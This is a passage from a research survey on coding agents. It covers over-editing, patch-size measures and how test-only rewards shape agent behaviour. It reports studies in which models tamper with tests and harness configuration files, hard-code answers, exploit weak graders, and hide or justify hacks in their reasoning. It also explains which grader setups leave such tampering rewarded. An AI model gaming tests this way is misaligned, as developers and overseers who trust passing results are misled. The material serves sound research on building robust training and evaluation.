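with size counted in files, in lines, and in callables (functions and other units that code can call). A patch that edits four files where the gold patch edits two has a ratio of 2 and a ρ of about 0.30. The comparison covers a finished model, whose habits come from every stage of its training. Applied to saved versions of a model from the beginning, middle and end of a reinforcement learning run, the same calculation would show whether that stage made its patches larger.

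### The nearest repository-level evidence

The closest thing to such a comparison comes from the Chinese company Xiaomi. In *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a 310-billion-parameter model, in two separate runs. One used only a pass-or-fail test reward. In the other, a grading model also ranked the passing patches on five criteria, including how minimal the changes were, and shifted credit towards the better ones.

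Claude Opus 5 then reviewed attempts from both runs on 30 DeepSWE tasks without knowing which run each came from. At the last checkpoint the runs shared, it gave the test-only run an average quality score of 3.70 out of 5 and the graded run 4.03. Minimality was among the criteria with the clearest differences across the checkpoints.

This is weak evidence that test-only training enlarges patches. The review has no baseline from before training, so the graded run may have learned to make smaller changes while the test-only run stayed the same. The reviewer also used the same five criteria that the graded run had trained on, which gave that run an advantage. The test-only run's pass rate on DeepSWE fell from 58.5% to 50.2% in eight training steps, after which Dong and colleagues stopped it. The average quality scores include failed attempts, so some of the gap may reflect the lower pass rate.

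Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on the same family of models, describes separate audits of the code from a maintainer's point of view. According to these audits, models trained without the grader "increasingly adopted" workarounds that raised their chances of passing. They added branches for compatibility problems that might never arise, exposed more of the code to outside use, relaxed validation, and caught errors and ignored them. Models trained with the grader tended to produce smaller patches that stayed within the request.

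The compatibility branches that this large model added on repository tasks look like the hedging that a reward can encourage when it ignores the scope of a change. But Xiaomi doesn't report how many patches the auditors read or how many lines and files those patches changed. Some of the workarounds would also add little to a line count, since code that catches an error and ignores it can be two lines long.

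## How often do current models change more than a task needs, and what do they add?

Current models often change more than a bug fix requires, but the rate depends on what counts as unnecessary. In short functions where the right fix is one or two lines, about a quarter of passing repairs from five leading models exceed that fix by more than 0.3 on a scale where 1 is roughly the whole function. In whole repositories, agents' patches are about twice as long as the developers' patches, but most of the extra length is tests and documentation.

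### Bugs with a known fix

Researchers can't tell whether an edit is too large unless they know how small it could have been, so Zhu and colleagues inserted the bugs themselves. They took 400 problems from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks with reference solutions and tests, and altered each solution in one or two places. For example, they swapped `<` for `<=`, shifted an index by one or reversed a sort order. They kept the altered program only if it failed its tests. Undoing the alteration is then a known fix, which changes a single token in half of the problems and at most two tokens in more than nine in ten.

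They compare programs token by token, ignoring comments and formatting. The distance d(X, Y) is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns X into Y, divided by the token count of the longer program. If C is the corrupted function, G the function with the gold patch applied and M the model's version, then

excess edit distance = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Suppose the corrupted function has 100 tokens and the gold patch replaces one. If a model's version replaces 31 tokens and keeps the same length, its excess is 0.31 − 0.01 = 0.30. The number of token edits is divided by the length of the longer program, which reduces the effect of long additions. A version that keeps all 100 tokens and adds 100 more has a distance of only 100/200, or 0.5.

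A short edit can still make code harder to follow, so Zhu and colleagues also measure added cognitive complexity. Cognitive complexity is a score that rises with each branch or loop, and rises more for nested ones. The added complexity is the model version's score minus the gold version's.

Excess edit distance matched reviewers' judgments better than added complexity did, with 94.8% agreement against 72.7% in the paired-repair test described earlier. But a high excess doesn't prove that an edit was unnecessary, because a bug can have more than one good fix. One annotator therefore read 100 passing repairs with high excess and found unnecessary edits in 79. Seventeen were valid local fixes that differed from the reference, and four were unclear. Excluding the unclear cases, 82.3% contained unnecessary edits.

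### Differences between models

The table shows eight of the models, all in versions that reason before answering. The plain request was "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The last column shows the result when the request also included an instruction to preserve the existing code.

| Model | Tests passed, plain request | Excess, plain request | Excess, with request to preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
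| Claude Opus 4.7 High | 91.2% | 0.075 | 0.059 |
| Grok 4.3 High | 86.3% | 0.097 | 0.048 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% | 0.145 | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 High | 85.0% | 0.149 | 0.079 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 High | 76.3% | 0.265 | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.5 High | 82.3% | 0.299 | 0.159 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.395 | 0.226 |
| GPT-5 High | 71.3% | 0.438 | 0.228 |

GPT-5.5 High has about four times the excess of Claude Opus 4.7 High. The models differed by a similar amount on the single input in the off-by-one example. In this table, the models that edit most also tend to pass less often, but a comparison between models can't show whether large edits help any one of them.

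More reasoning doesn't reliably produce smaller edits. With the plain request, it slightly reduced the excess for most of the models that Zhu and colleagues compared, but slightly raised it for Opus 4.7. It also made GPT-5.5's repairs noticeably more complex. Larger models don't reliably make smaller edits either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the excess rose from 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter model to 0.127 for the 32-billion-parameter one, although larger models generally fixed more bugs.

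Models also make large edits when fixing bugs they can usually fix. Among the bug types that led to the most over-editing, models were best at fixing errors in slice bounds, such as `x[a+1:b]` in place of `x[a:b]`, and passed 87.4% of the time. Those fixes also had the largest excess, at 0.353. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a one-token error like this can look like a sign of a larger problem, so the model treats the surrounding code as suspect.

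The amount of unnecessary change varies widely between repairs, which averages hide. In a larger set of 2,000 corrupted programs, five frontier models produced 8,195 passing repairs. About 32% were no larger than the known fix, another 43% exceeded it by up to 0.3, and 25% exceeded it by more. The extreme cases, with an excess of at least 0.5, made up 6.5%.

### What the extra code does

Those extreme cases are the 530 large repairs mentioned earlier. GPT-5.5 labelled each one without being told which model had written it, and it could assign several labels to the same repair.

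| Pattern | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalization: broad checks and fallbacks | 64.2% | The fix was to correct one guard on numeric data. GPT-5.5 also added JSON parsing and handling for several other input types. |
| Data-flow rewrite: solving the task again | 63.2% | DeepSeek V3.2 replaced a simple count of fruit with its own dictionaries and loops. |
| Contract drift: changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% | GPT-5.5 wrote measurements to a file as one JSON array instead of one record per line. |
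| Feature accretion: unrequested features | 23.6% | DeepSeek V3.2 added a curve, mean lines, a legend and a grid to a plot. |
| Dependency fallback: backup resources or hardcoded data | 3.2% | GPT-5.5 added its own list of common words in case the usual one was missing. |

Contract drift is the most worrying of these for anyone who relies on tests. The repair that writes a single JSON array passes every test, but it would break another program that reads the file line by line. A team can anticipate a longer review but may not discover a changed file format until after release.

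The percentages depend partly on one model. GPT-5.5 wrote about 40% of the 530 repairs, and excluding its repairs lowers the share of defensive generalization to 53.0% and raises that of rewrites to 69.7%. The labels for contract drift are also less certain, because five models that independently labelled a sample agreed only moderately on contract drift but closely on added features and defensive checks.

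### What a request for restraint changes

Zhu and colleagues' second request added only an instruction to "keep as much of the original code as possible". Across 50 model settings, mean excess edit distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and added complexity fell by 26.6%. The models' pass rate also rose by 2.3 percentage points.

The extra clause contains no information about the bug. If a model makes a smaller correct repair after reading it, the model could already make that repair but did not do so by default. Much of the over-editing in this benchmark therefore comes from how models interpret the task. The plain request may contribute, since "fix and complete" could suggest that the function is unfinished.

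Even with the clause, GPT-5.5 High has about twice the excess that Opus 4.7 High has without it. A firmer instruction might narrow the gap further. Qwen3-14B had an excess of 0.123 with the plain request, 0.074 with the clause and 0.024 when told to change at most three lines, while its pass rate stayed at about 79–80%. But that is one fairly small model, and a three-line limit suits this benchmark because no gold patch touches more than two lines.

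### Precision when there are several bugs

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* tests models on harder programs, most of them with up to four one-line bugs each. It measures edit precision, with a small allowance for fixes slightly longer than the reference, and recall, the share of bugs that the model fixes. If a program has two one-line bugs and a model fixes both while changing ten lines, its recall is 100%, but its precision may be as low as 20%.

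Even when instructed to edit minimally, GPT-5.1-Codex had a precision of only 39.7%, although it passed the tests 76.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about as often, at 75.7%, but had a precision of 71.8%. These scores somewhat understate how well the models handle everyday bugs, because the researchers removed 1,838 examples that at least seven of the nine models had repaired perfectly.

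When the researchers dropped the instruction, precision fell for every model they compared. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 40 percentage points, and GPT-5.1-Codex ended below 20%. This supports the idea that models rewrite broadly by default, but GPT-5.1-Codex's low score even with the instruction shows that the instruction doesn't always prevent it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could run tests and read the errors, but still reached a precision of only about 50%.

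A second set of 484 programs has longer bugs, and nearly half the programs are source files from real repositories. On this set, GPT-5.5 passed 84.3% of the time with a precision of 60.9%, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed 75.8% of the time with a precision of 77.8%. Zhu and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 passed tests more often than GPT-5.5, so which model repairs more programs depends on the benchmark. On both benchmarks, GPT-5.5 changes more code than it needs to.

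The two studies differ on how often unnecessary edits add checks. The debugging researchers inspected passing repairs that had fixed every bug but scored below full precision. They found that 66.8% of the edits altered blocks of correct code and only 9.8% added redundant checks. Zhu and colleagues found added checks more often, and not only in the largest repairs. Among passing repairs with an excess between 0.1 and 0.3, 34.4% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 11.4% solved the task again. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the debugging researchers gave each edit one category, while Zhu and colleagues counted whole repairs, which could have several labels.

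### What maintainers reject

Benchmarks like these compare an edit with a reference, but they don't measure whether a maintainer would accept it. In March 2026, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, compared maintainers' decisions with test results. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the Python projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years before.

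The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so some of their rejections reflect differences in taste or standards. METR adjusts for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose patches the maintainers would merge for 34% of tasks therefore scores 50%. On average, the models' adjusted scores were still 24 percentage points below their scores from the automated grader. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points.

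For each rejection the maintainer gave one main reason, and the three categories relate to scope in different ways:

- **Core functionality** means that the patch doesn't resolve the issue or has bugs. This is a failure of the fix, whatever its size, and it shows that the tests were too weak to catch it.
- **Breaks other code** means that the patch touches unrelated code and causes breakages there. This is a problem of scope, and one that better pass-to-pass tests could catch.
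- **Code quality** includes verbose code, which concerns scope, but also departures from the project's standards, which may not.

METR groups verbosity with style, so its figures don't show how many patches maintainers rejected for being too large. The 24-point gap covers everything the tests miss, and over-editing is only part of that. METR did find GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, which is consistent with GPT-5's very high excess in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark.

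The review also left out some scope problems, because METR deleted stray debugging files before the maintainers saw the patches and told the maintainers to disregard missing tests. In another respect, the agents faced harder conditions than in ordinary work, since they had a single attempt and a human contributor can revise a patch after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is several generations behind current models.

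### Patch size in whole repositories

In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) examined 28 systems on SWE-bench Verified. They found that the median system's successful patches had 122% more total changes than the developers' patches and 44% higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through the code.

Asking for minimal patches hardly reduced their excess size, although such requests had more effect on short functions. Luo and colleagues attribute the size to the systems' design, because they refine their patches repeatedly and read a lot of surrounding code. Much of the extra material wasn't needed to pass the tests. When Luo and colleagues trained a small model to shorten finished patches from four systems, the average size fell from 242% above the developers' patches to 4% above, and the systems resolved at least as many issues as before.

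The choice of benchmark affects how large a model's patches appear relative to the reference patches. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* found that Claude Opus 4.6's passing patches were typically close in size to the reference on three benchmarks, larger on FeatBench and smaller on FeatureBench. FeatBench gives the agent no hints about how to implement a feature, which may lead it to build more. In FeatureBench, comments and documentation make up a third of the reference patches, and an agent can leave them out and still pass. A difference in size can therefore reflect how the benchmark's makers chose the reference.

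In the same comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about as many files as the reference in 17% of its successful runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41% and Opus 4.6 in 54%. Three Qwen models changed more than twice as many files as the reference in roughly 60–70% of their successful runs. But each model solved a different set of tasks, and the Qwen models ran in different agent software, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the model.

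### Removing one block at a time

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) tested whether the extra lines in a patch do anything useful, which can't be judged from size alone. They collected 7,660 successful patches that 18 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote as agents in GitHub's Copilot CLI. They split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, that block wasn't needed to pass them.

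On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed slightly less code than the developers did, with 0.86 times as many lines. The ratio is 1.09 when all files except tests are counted. It rises to 2.33, close to Luo and colleagues' figure, when the agents' tests are included but the developers' tests are not, because SWE-bench stores those separately from the gold patch.

Goel and colleagues call a block extra if the tests pass without it, and they count every edit to a test file as extra because the grader discards those edits. By this definition, 61% of the extra edits on SWE-bench Verified were tests, 21% were code, 13% were documentation, and the rest were comments and formatting. Many of the tests were worth having, and a reviewer who wants a small diff may still want them. When the researchers planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code, the agents' tests caught 68% of them, while the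 projects' existing tests in the same files caught 46%.

The mix was different on DeepSWE, where agents build larger features. Code made up 58% of the extra edits there, and tests only 26%.

In agents' patches on SWE-benchVerified, an average of 11% of the code blocks could be removed without making the tests fail. The average for developers' own patches was 14%. These per-patch averages understate the share of removable code because many patches have only one block, and removing it would remove the whole fix. If every block counts equally, the shares are about 26% for agents and 33% for developers.

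### Unneeded by the tests, or by anyone?

A third of the developers' code can't all be waste, so the tests must miss things that people wanted. To find them, Goel and colleagues had a language model write short scripts that called the code in question. They ran each script on the agent's full patch, the patch without the block, and the developers' version.

For 36% of the agents' unneeded blocks, the developers' version behaved like the full patch, so the block did something the developers also wanted but hadn't tested. For 45%, the developers' version behaved like the patch without the block, which suggests the agent had added behaviour nobody asked for. Removing the block made no difference the scripts could detect for 11%, and the rest gave mixed or unclear results.

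Counting the first group as needed reverses the comparison with developers. The unneeded share becomes 7.5% for agents and 3% for developers, and 12 of the 18 models do significantly worse than the developers, while none does better. But this standard favours the developers because it uses their patch to decide what was needed, so any block of theirs that changes behaviour counts as needed. If every block that changes behaviour counts as needed, no matter who wrote it, the agents again have a slightly lower unneeded share. The evidence that agents write more unnecessary code than people is therefore weak, but agents do often add behaviour that the developers left out.

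Reviewers can't skim past such additions. Of all the blocks of code that the tests didn't need, 89% changed what the program did, for example by raising an error on an unusual input or by suppressing an error.

Models that solve about the same number of tasks can differ greatly in how much unneeded code they leave. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both resolved about 81% of SWE-bench Verified, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23, so a high test score doesn't require the extra code. GPT models made the largest edits in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark but don't stand out here, and GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest share of unneeded code of all. The GPT models here are newer and work as agents, and either change could explain the difference.

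Agents are also only moderately good at spotting unnecessary changes in their own patches. Goel and colleagues showed each finished patch to the model that wrote it, or to a closely related model, and asked it to drop every block it couldn't justify. By the stricter standard, about two-thirds of the dropped blocks were unneeded, but the models found only 36% of all unneeded blocks. A model can often avoid over-editing short functions when asked, but in a repository it may not recognize which parts of its patch are unnecessary.

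### Where the habit could come from

Goel and colleagues found that agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code blocks while constructing the fix itself. Only 4% came from steps in which the agent was exploring or reproducing the bug, so few were left over from debugging. Moving a model to different agent software changed the share of its code that was needed by less than two percentage points. Both results suggest that the habit comes mostly from the model, and so probably from its training.

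These studies don't show which part of training leads models to change more than a task needs. The researchers had no records of how companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google trained their closed models. A test-only reward could teach a model to add input checks, but so could example solutions full of such checks, or human raters who prefer answers that look thorough. The resulting diffs could be the same, and comparing GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 can't separate these causes because OpenAI and Anthropic may differ in all three.

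In Goel and colleagues' data, models that resolved more DeepSWE tasks also left more unneeded code, with a rank correlation of −0.59 between the share of tasks resolved and the share of code needed. This would fit the test-reward explanation, since heavier training on tests could produce both. But stronger models may also foresee more edge cases than the tests check. The correlation is based on only 17 models, and on SWE-bench Verified it is only −0.10.

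## When does the reward pay an agent to edit tests or add dependencies?

Editing a test or installing a package can raise an agent's reward only if the change is still in place when the grader runs. Some graders run the tests in the agent's container as the agent left it. Others extract the agent's patch, apply it to a clean container and restore the official tests before running them. An edited test can turn a fail into a pass in the agent's container but normally has no effect in the clean one. Even when editing tests would raise the reward, agents seldom do it on problems that can be solved without cheating, but they do it much more often when the tests contradict the task.

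### Grading the container and grading the patch

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes training environments that run hidden tests on either the agent's final repository state or its proposed patch. SWE-Master, for example, grades the patch on a clean copy of the repository. The choice of what to test determines which of the agent's changes can affect the score.

| Change by the agent | Tests run in the agent's container | Patch applied to a clean container, official tests restored |
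|---|---|---|
| Edits an official test | Can raise the score, unless the grader replaces the file first | No effect |
| Changes the test configuration or a shared test helper | Can raise the score | Can raise the score if the patch includes the file and the grader doesn't restore it |
| Installs a package | The package stays available, so code that needs it can pass | The package is missing, so code that needs it fails |
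| Adds a package to the project's dependency list | No effect until something installs it | Available only if the grader installs from the list |

Suppose a task has one fail-to-pass test and 50 pass-to-pass tests. The agent's fix passes the new test but breaks one of the old ones, so the reward should be zero. The agent then edits the old test to accept the broken behaviour. If the grader runs the tests in the agent's container, all 51 pass and the reward is 1. If two of the other seven rollouts in the GRPO group solved the task properly, the agent gets the same advantage as those two, about +1.29. If the grader restores the original test before running it, the agent's reward is zero and its advantage is about −0.58.

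Keeping the fail-to-pass tests out of the agent's container gives some protection, because the agent can't edit files that aren't there. But the container usually still includes the older tests and the files that control how the tests run.

Those control files are a weak point in patch grading too. A test configuration is normally a text file in the repository, so the agent's edits to it become part of the patch and carry over to the clean container. Restoring only the official test files leaves those edits in place. The grader also has to restore the configuration and shared helpers, or run the tests in a way that ignores the agent's versions. Checking that every expected test ran and passed helps because a skipped test then counts as a failure. However, this check relies on an accurate report of the results.

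An installed package usually sits outside the repository, so it doesn't appear in the diff. Patch grading therefore removes it without any special rule.

### Useful test edits and tampering

Changing tests is a normal part of fixing software. SWE-bench used only pull requests that changed test files, so every human fix in it came with a test edit. Agents' tests can be valuable too. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, tests written by agents caught more planted bugs than the projects' existing tests in the same files.

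Editing a test is tampering unless the requested behaviour calls for it. Suppose an issue asks for a date function to raise an error on an empty string instead of returning nothing. An existing test expects the old behaviour, so somebody has to update it. If the agent also relaxes a neighbouring test because its rewrite of the function gets leap years wrong, that is tampering. Both edits may be in the same file, so a rule based only on file names can't distinguish them.

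Patch grading discards all of the agent's test edits, so the grader doesn't have to judge them. The grader must then restore the versions of the tests that match the finished fix. If it restored the old test for the empty string, a correct solution would fail. The agent also gets no direct reward for writing good tests, although a new test may still help it find the bug.

Some test changes are neither useful nor an attempt to raise the score. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that Google's Gemini CLI sometimes deleted the test script after its solution had passed. They suggest that training had taught the model to clean up its own temporary test files. The solutions were correct, so the deletions did not raise the score, but losing a test file this way would still annoy a developer.

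### Behaviour and success in the Qwen team's rollouts

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team used an automated review to label behaviour in rollouts of its Qwen-Turbo model on training tasks. The model resolved 59.99% of tasks across all rollouts. It passed less often in rollouts where it tampered with tests or the harness, and more often in rollouts where it retrieved an existing fix. The last column of the table multiplies the previous two to give the share of all rollouts that showed the behaviour and also passed.

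| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Resolved | Showed the behaviour and passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tampering: changing tests or expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% | 1.7% |
| Harness tampering: changing how the tests run | 8.25% | 41.47% | 3.4% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | 15.5% |
| Retrieving an existing fix | 4.32% | 72.34% | 3.1% |

Tampering and overfitting are only weakly associated with failure. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation with success is −0.051 for test tampering and about −0.11 for both harness tampering and overfitting. These correlations also compare rollouts on different tasks, whereas GRPO compares rollouts on the same task. If agents tamper mainly when they are stuck, tampering will correlate with failure even if it raises their chance of passing.

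An invented example shows how this can happen:

| | With tampering | Without tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 4 of 5 pass (80%) | 76 of 95 pass (80%) |
| Hard tasks | 10 of 25 pass (40%) | 15 of 75 pass (20%) |
| All tasks | 14 of 30 pass (47%) | 91 of 170 pass (54%) |

Here tampering doubles the pass rate on hard tasks and makes no difference on easy ones, yet it looks harmful when all the tasks are combined. A GRPO group on a hard task would tend to reinforce tampering. The Qwen team's table doesn't separate the rollouts by task, so it can't rule out this pattern.

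Some evidence suggests that difficulty prompts shortcuts. Gui gave coding models 20 tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel, and found that attempts to recover the original fix were rare on easy problems and concentrated on the hardest ones. The models usually tried this after an honest attempt had stalled. They couldn't edit any files, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would also have edited the tests.

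Tampering can still do harm despite the lower pass rates. About 1.7% of all rollouts in the Qwen data involved test tampering and still earned the reward. Training on those rollouts reinforces all their steps, including the tampering, whether or not it caused them to pass. When an agent tampers with tests after training, no grader restores them, so a user who merges the agent's whole patch also merges the weakened tests.

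The labels are also broad. In one example of test tampering, the agent noted an instruction not to modify the tests and created a separate test file to reproduce a bug in Django, a web framework. The reviewers counted this as breaking the instruction, but the agent didn't weaken any existing test. Harness tampering includes changes to timeouts and required package versions, some of which may be legitimate. If many of the labelled rollouts contain harmless edits, the table gives a poor estimate of how well deliberate tampering is rewarded.

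The Qwen team collected this data after hardening the environment and suggests that hardening reduced the advantage of several known shortcuts. That may be right, but the table has no figures from before the hardening to compare. The team describes two measures, removing later commits from the repository's history and disabling network access for tasks that don't need it. Both make it harder to find the original fix, but neither stops an agent from editing a test, so tampering might have had the same negative association without them.

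Retrieving an existing fix was still associated with a higher pass rate in the hardened environment. The software company Cursor also found that scores fell under a stricter harness that limited access to known fixes. The pass rate of Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting dropped from 91.2% to 82.0%. Restoring the tests wouldn't remove this advantage, because a patch copied from the original developers passes the official tests.

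### Training with a weak evaluator

The clearest evidence that a reward can teach a model to manipulate its tests comes from an experiment with two evaluators. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on hard programming-contest problems. Each model submitted a solution and could add supporting files. The evaluator that set the reward loaded those files from the same folder as its tests, so a submission could interfere with testing. A grader that trusts the agent's container has the same weakness.

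The researchers audited the submissions with a stricter evaluator that ran the solution in an isolated process, called the required function directly and compared the answers itself. They counted a submission as a confirmed hack only if it contained one of three known ways to manipulate the tests, passed the weak evaluator and failed the strict one. These criteria exclude suspicious code that had no effect and ordinary solutions that the strict evaluator rejected for some other reason.

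In one set of runs, the system prompt described the weaknesses. Some versions of the prompt asked the model to exploit them and others told it not to. For all four models, the pass rate on the weak evaluator rose during 500 steps of GRPO while the pass rate on the strict evaluator stayed near zero. Prohibiting exploitation delayed and reduced it but didn't prevent it.

In another set, the prompt didn't mention the weaknesses. Instead, the models had read synthetic documents about the testing environment before reinforcement learning, much as a model might learn from ordinary software documentation. All four again learned to exploit the weak evaluator, and the known methods accounted for most of the gap between the two pass rates. Hu and colleagues also found that the Qwen models fooled the strict evaluator on some tasks, mainly by writing the answers to particular test cases into their code.

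A trainer who read only the models' written reasoning would have missed many of the hacks. In the runs with synthetic documents, a judge model found that the reasoning hid the hack or presented it as legitimate in about 30% of cases for the two Qwen models and in nearly all cases for Llama and Gemma.

The experiment made hacking unusually attractive. The researchers gave the models knowledge of the weaknesses, and the problems were hard for models of this size, so honest attempts rarely earned anything. The results show that a weak evaluator can reward manipulation until it becomes common. Because the researchers used the strict evaluator only for auditing, the results don't show what the same models would have learned from it.

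Stronger models sometimes copied the trick without further training. Hu and colleagues gave other models five passing submissions from a trained agent as reference code for new problems. When that agent's trick used a test configuration file, 73.6% of Claude Opus 4.7's submissions were confirmed hacks, as were 73.0% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The rate was 15.7% for Claude Opus 5, 3.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.2% for GPT-5.5, and most of the open-weight models were also near zero. The researchers suggest that such a file looks like ordinary, reusable test setup. A human reviewer might trust it for the same reason.

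### How often models edit tests

On ordinary problems, models rarely edit tests to earn a pass. Gabor and colleagues gave three companies' coding agents 154 hard programming problems, with a test script and test cases that the agents could open and change. On the 145 problems whose tests were fair, the share of attempts that modified the testing procedure was:

- 0% for OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5
- 0% for Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4
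- 0.7%, or one attempt, for Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro

The one test modification didn't change the result, because Gemini's solution also passed the original tests. Writing answers to known test cases into the code was almost as rare, at 0.7% for Codex, 2.1% for Claude Code and 0% for Gemini. Editing the tests could still have improved many of Claude Code's results, since it produced a legitimate, correct solution to only 42.1% of the problems.

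The other nine problems had tests that rejected some valid answers. Codex hard-coded answers to test cases on four of them, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. None of the agents modified the tests. Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but the contrast suggests that agents are much more likely to hard-code answers when a test is unfair.

For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took tasks from existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench, and changed the tests to contradict the written task, so that an agent could pass only by violating the task. The agents could read and edit the tests, although they were told not to change them and to stop if they found a flaw.

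GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected result was wrong, but on only 2.9% of short programming problems altered in the same way. On SWE-bench tasks whose tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 50%. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder modified the tests in more than 79% of their successful cheats on these tasks, while OpenAI's models more often special-cased the tests or used other workarounds.

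These rates are weak evidence of how often agents cheat when an honest solution exists. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench as a measure of whether models can fabricate a pass, not whether they choose to when they don't need to. The rates still matter for training because some real tasks are unfair too, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro found. If an honest solution to such a task almost never passes, the few rollouts in which the agent gets around the tests receive a large advantage. Hidden tests limit this danger because an agent can't easily work around a test it can't see.

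Zhong and colleagues also tested the remedy that patch graders use, making the tests read-only and undoing any changes to them before scoring. This prevented agents from gaining by editing tests and kept their scores on the original benchmark close to normal. It worked especially well for Opus 4.1, which had relied mainly on such edits, but other models could still special-case the tests. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero but lowered scores on the original benchmark.

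On short problems with contradictory tests, the strictest prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On SWE-bench, a stricter prompt reduced it only from 66% to 54%. Letting GPT-5 stop and ask for human help reduced its SWE-bench rate further, from 54% to 9%, but Opus 4.1 improved much less. A training environment that doesn't reward agents for reporting a bad test may therefore lack a simple alternative to cheating.

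Newer models still cheat on impossible coding tasks. According to the technology site All Things How, Anthropic measured a hacking rate of 45% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A prompt against hacking lowered the rate to 37.5% for Opus 4.6 and 12.5% for Opus 4.7. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's rates as 37.5% without such a prompt and 20.0% with one. These rates cover all kinds of hacking, so the share of attempts that edited a test may be lower.

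Gabor and colleagues, whose later tests included Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, found no significant overall trend in reward hacking over time. It declined among Anthropic's reasoning models, but the problems stayed the same while the models improved. So the newer models may have needed fewer shortcuts, and might still take them on harder tasks.

### Special-casing the visible tests

An agent can overfit to visible tests without editing them, by writing code that works only for the cases they check. Restoring the test files doesn't prevent this. Overfitting raises the reward if the grader uses the visible tests, but much less if it uses hidden tests with different inputs. That may partly explain why overfitting was associated with a lower pass rate in the Qwen data, even though it appeared in 30% of rollouts.

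*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between visible and hidden test results on 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the hidden tests used the same features together. Agents nearly always passed the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program.

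One agent produced a supposed compiler of 2,900 lines that had memorized the test inputs. Special-casing can therefore add a lot of code, and a reward based on the visible tests would reinforce all of it. But Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, including cases where an agent built each feature honestly but failed to make the features work together. The gap is therefore better evidence that visible tests overstate quality than that agents deliberately game them.

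Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix and remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour, and that reward hacking in reinforcement learning gets harder to reduce as models advance.

### When a new dependency pays

A new dependency can be a sensible choice. If a program needs to read a new file format, a well-tested package may be safer than 300 lines of new code. But the maintainers then have to update the package and check it for security problems, and a reward based only on tests doesn't account for that work.

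When the tests run in the agent's own container, installing a package raises the expected reward whenever it makes the tests more likely to pass. Suppose four rollouts write their own file reader and two of them pass, while four others install a package and all pass. Training then makes the agent more likely to install the package, even if the maintainers would rather avoid it.

In a clean container without the package, the same four solutions fail when the program tries to load it. They may also break existing tests that load the same file, and training would then discourage using the package, even if it suited the task. If the grader installs dependencies that the patch adds to the dependency list, using the package is rewarded again, provided the agent listed it. Whether the model learns to add packages can therefore depend on whether the grader installs them, which is unrelated to what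 the maintainers want.

An agent without network access usually can't download packages. The Qwen team's rule of disabling the network for most self-contained tasks would therefore also limit what a model can learn about adding dependencies, because its training may include no examples of a new package succeeding or failing.

These figures give only a rough idea of how often agents change dependencies. Zhu and colleagues found dependency fallbacks in 3.2% of the largest repairs, but not all of these were new packages. In the Qwen data, changes to required package versions count as harness tampering, which appeared in 8.25% of rollouts. That category also includes several other changes, so dependency changes probably account for only part of it. The table has no separate row for them, so it can't show whether they raised the pass rate.

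AIDev, a collection of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub, could provide a better count of how often agents add packages to real projects and how often maintainers accept the additions. But pull requests don't record the rewards a model received in training, so a high rate wouldn't show that test rewards had caused it. Trainers could check this directly by recording which rollouts add a package and comparing their pass rates with those of other rollouts on the same task.

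## How can diff size enter the reward, and do such penalties work?

Trainers can add an edit-size penalty to a test-based reward, and this works on short functions. Models trained with such a penalty make much smaller repairs than models trained on correctness alone, and they usually pass the tests about as often. The published formulas differ in what they compare an edit with, and some can score a long correct repair below a failed one. The evidence for whole repositories is limited because the one team discussed below that used an edit penalty on repository tasks didn't compare training with and without the penalty.

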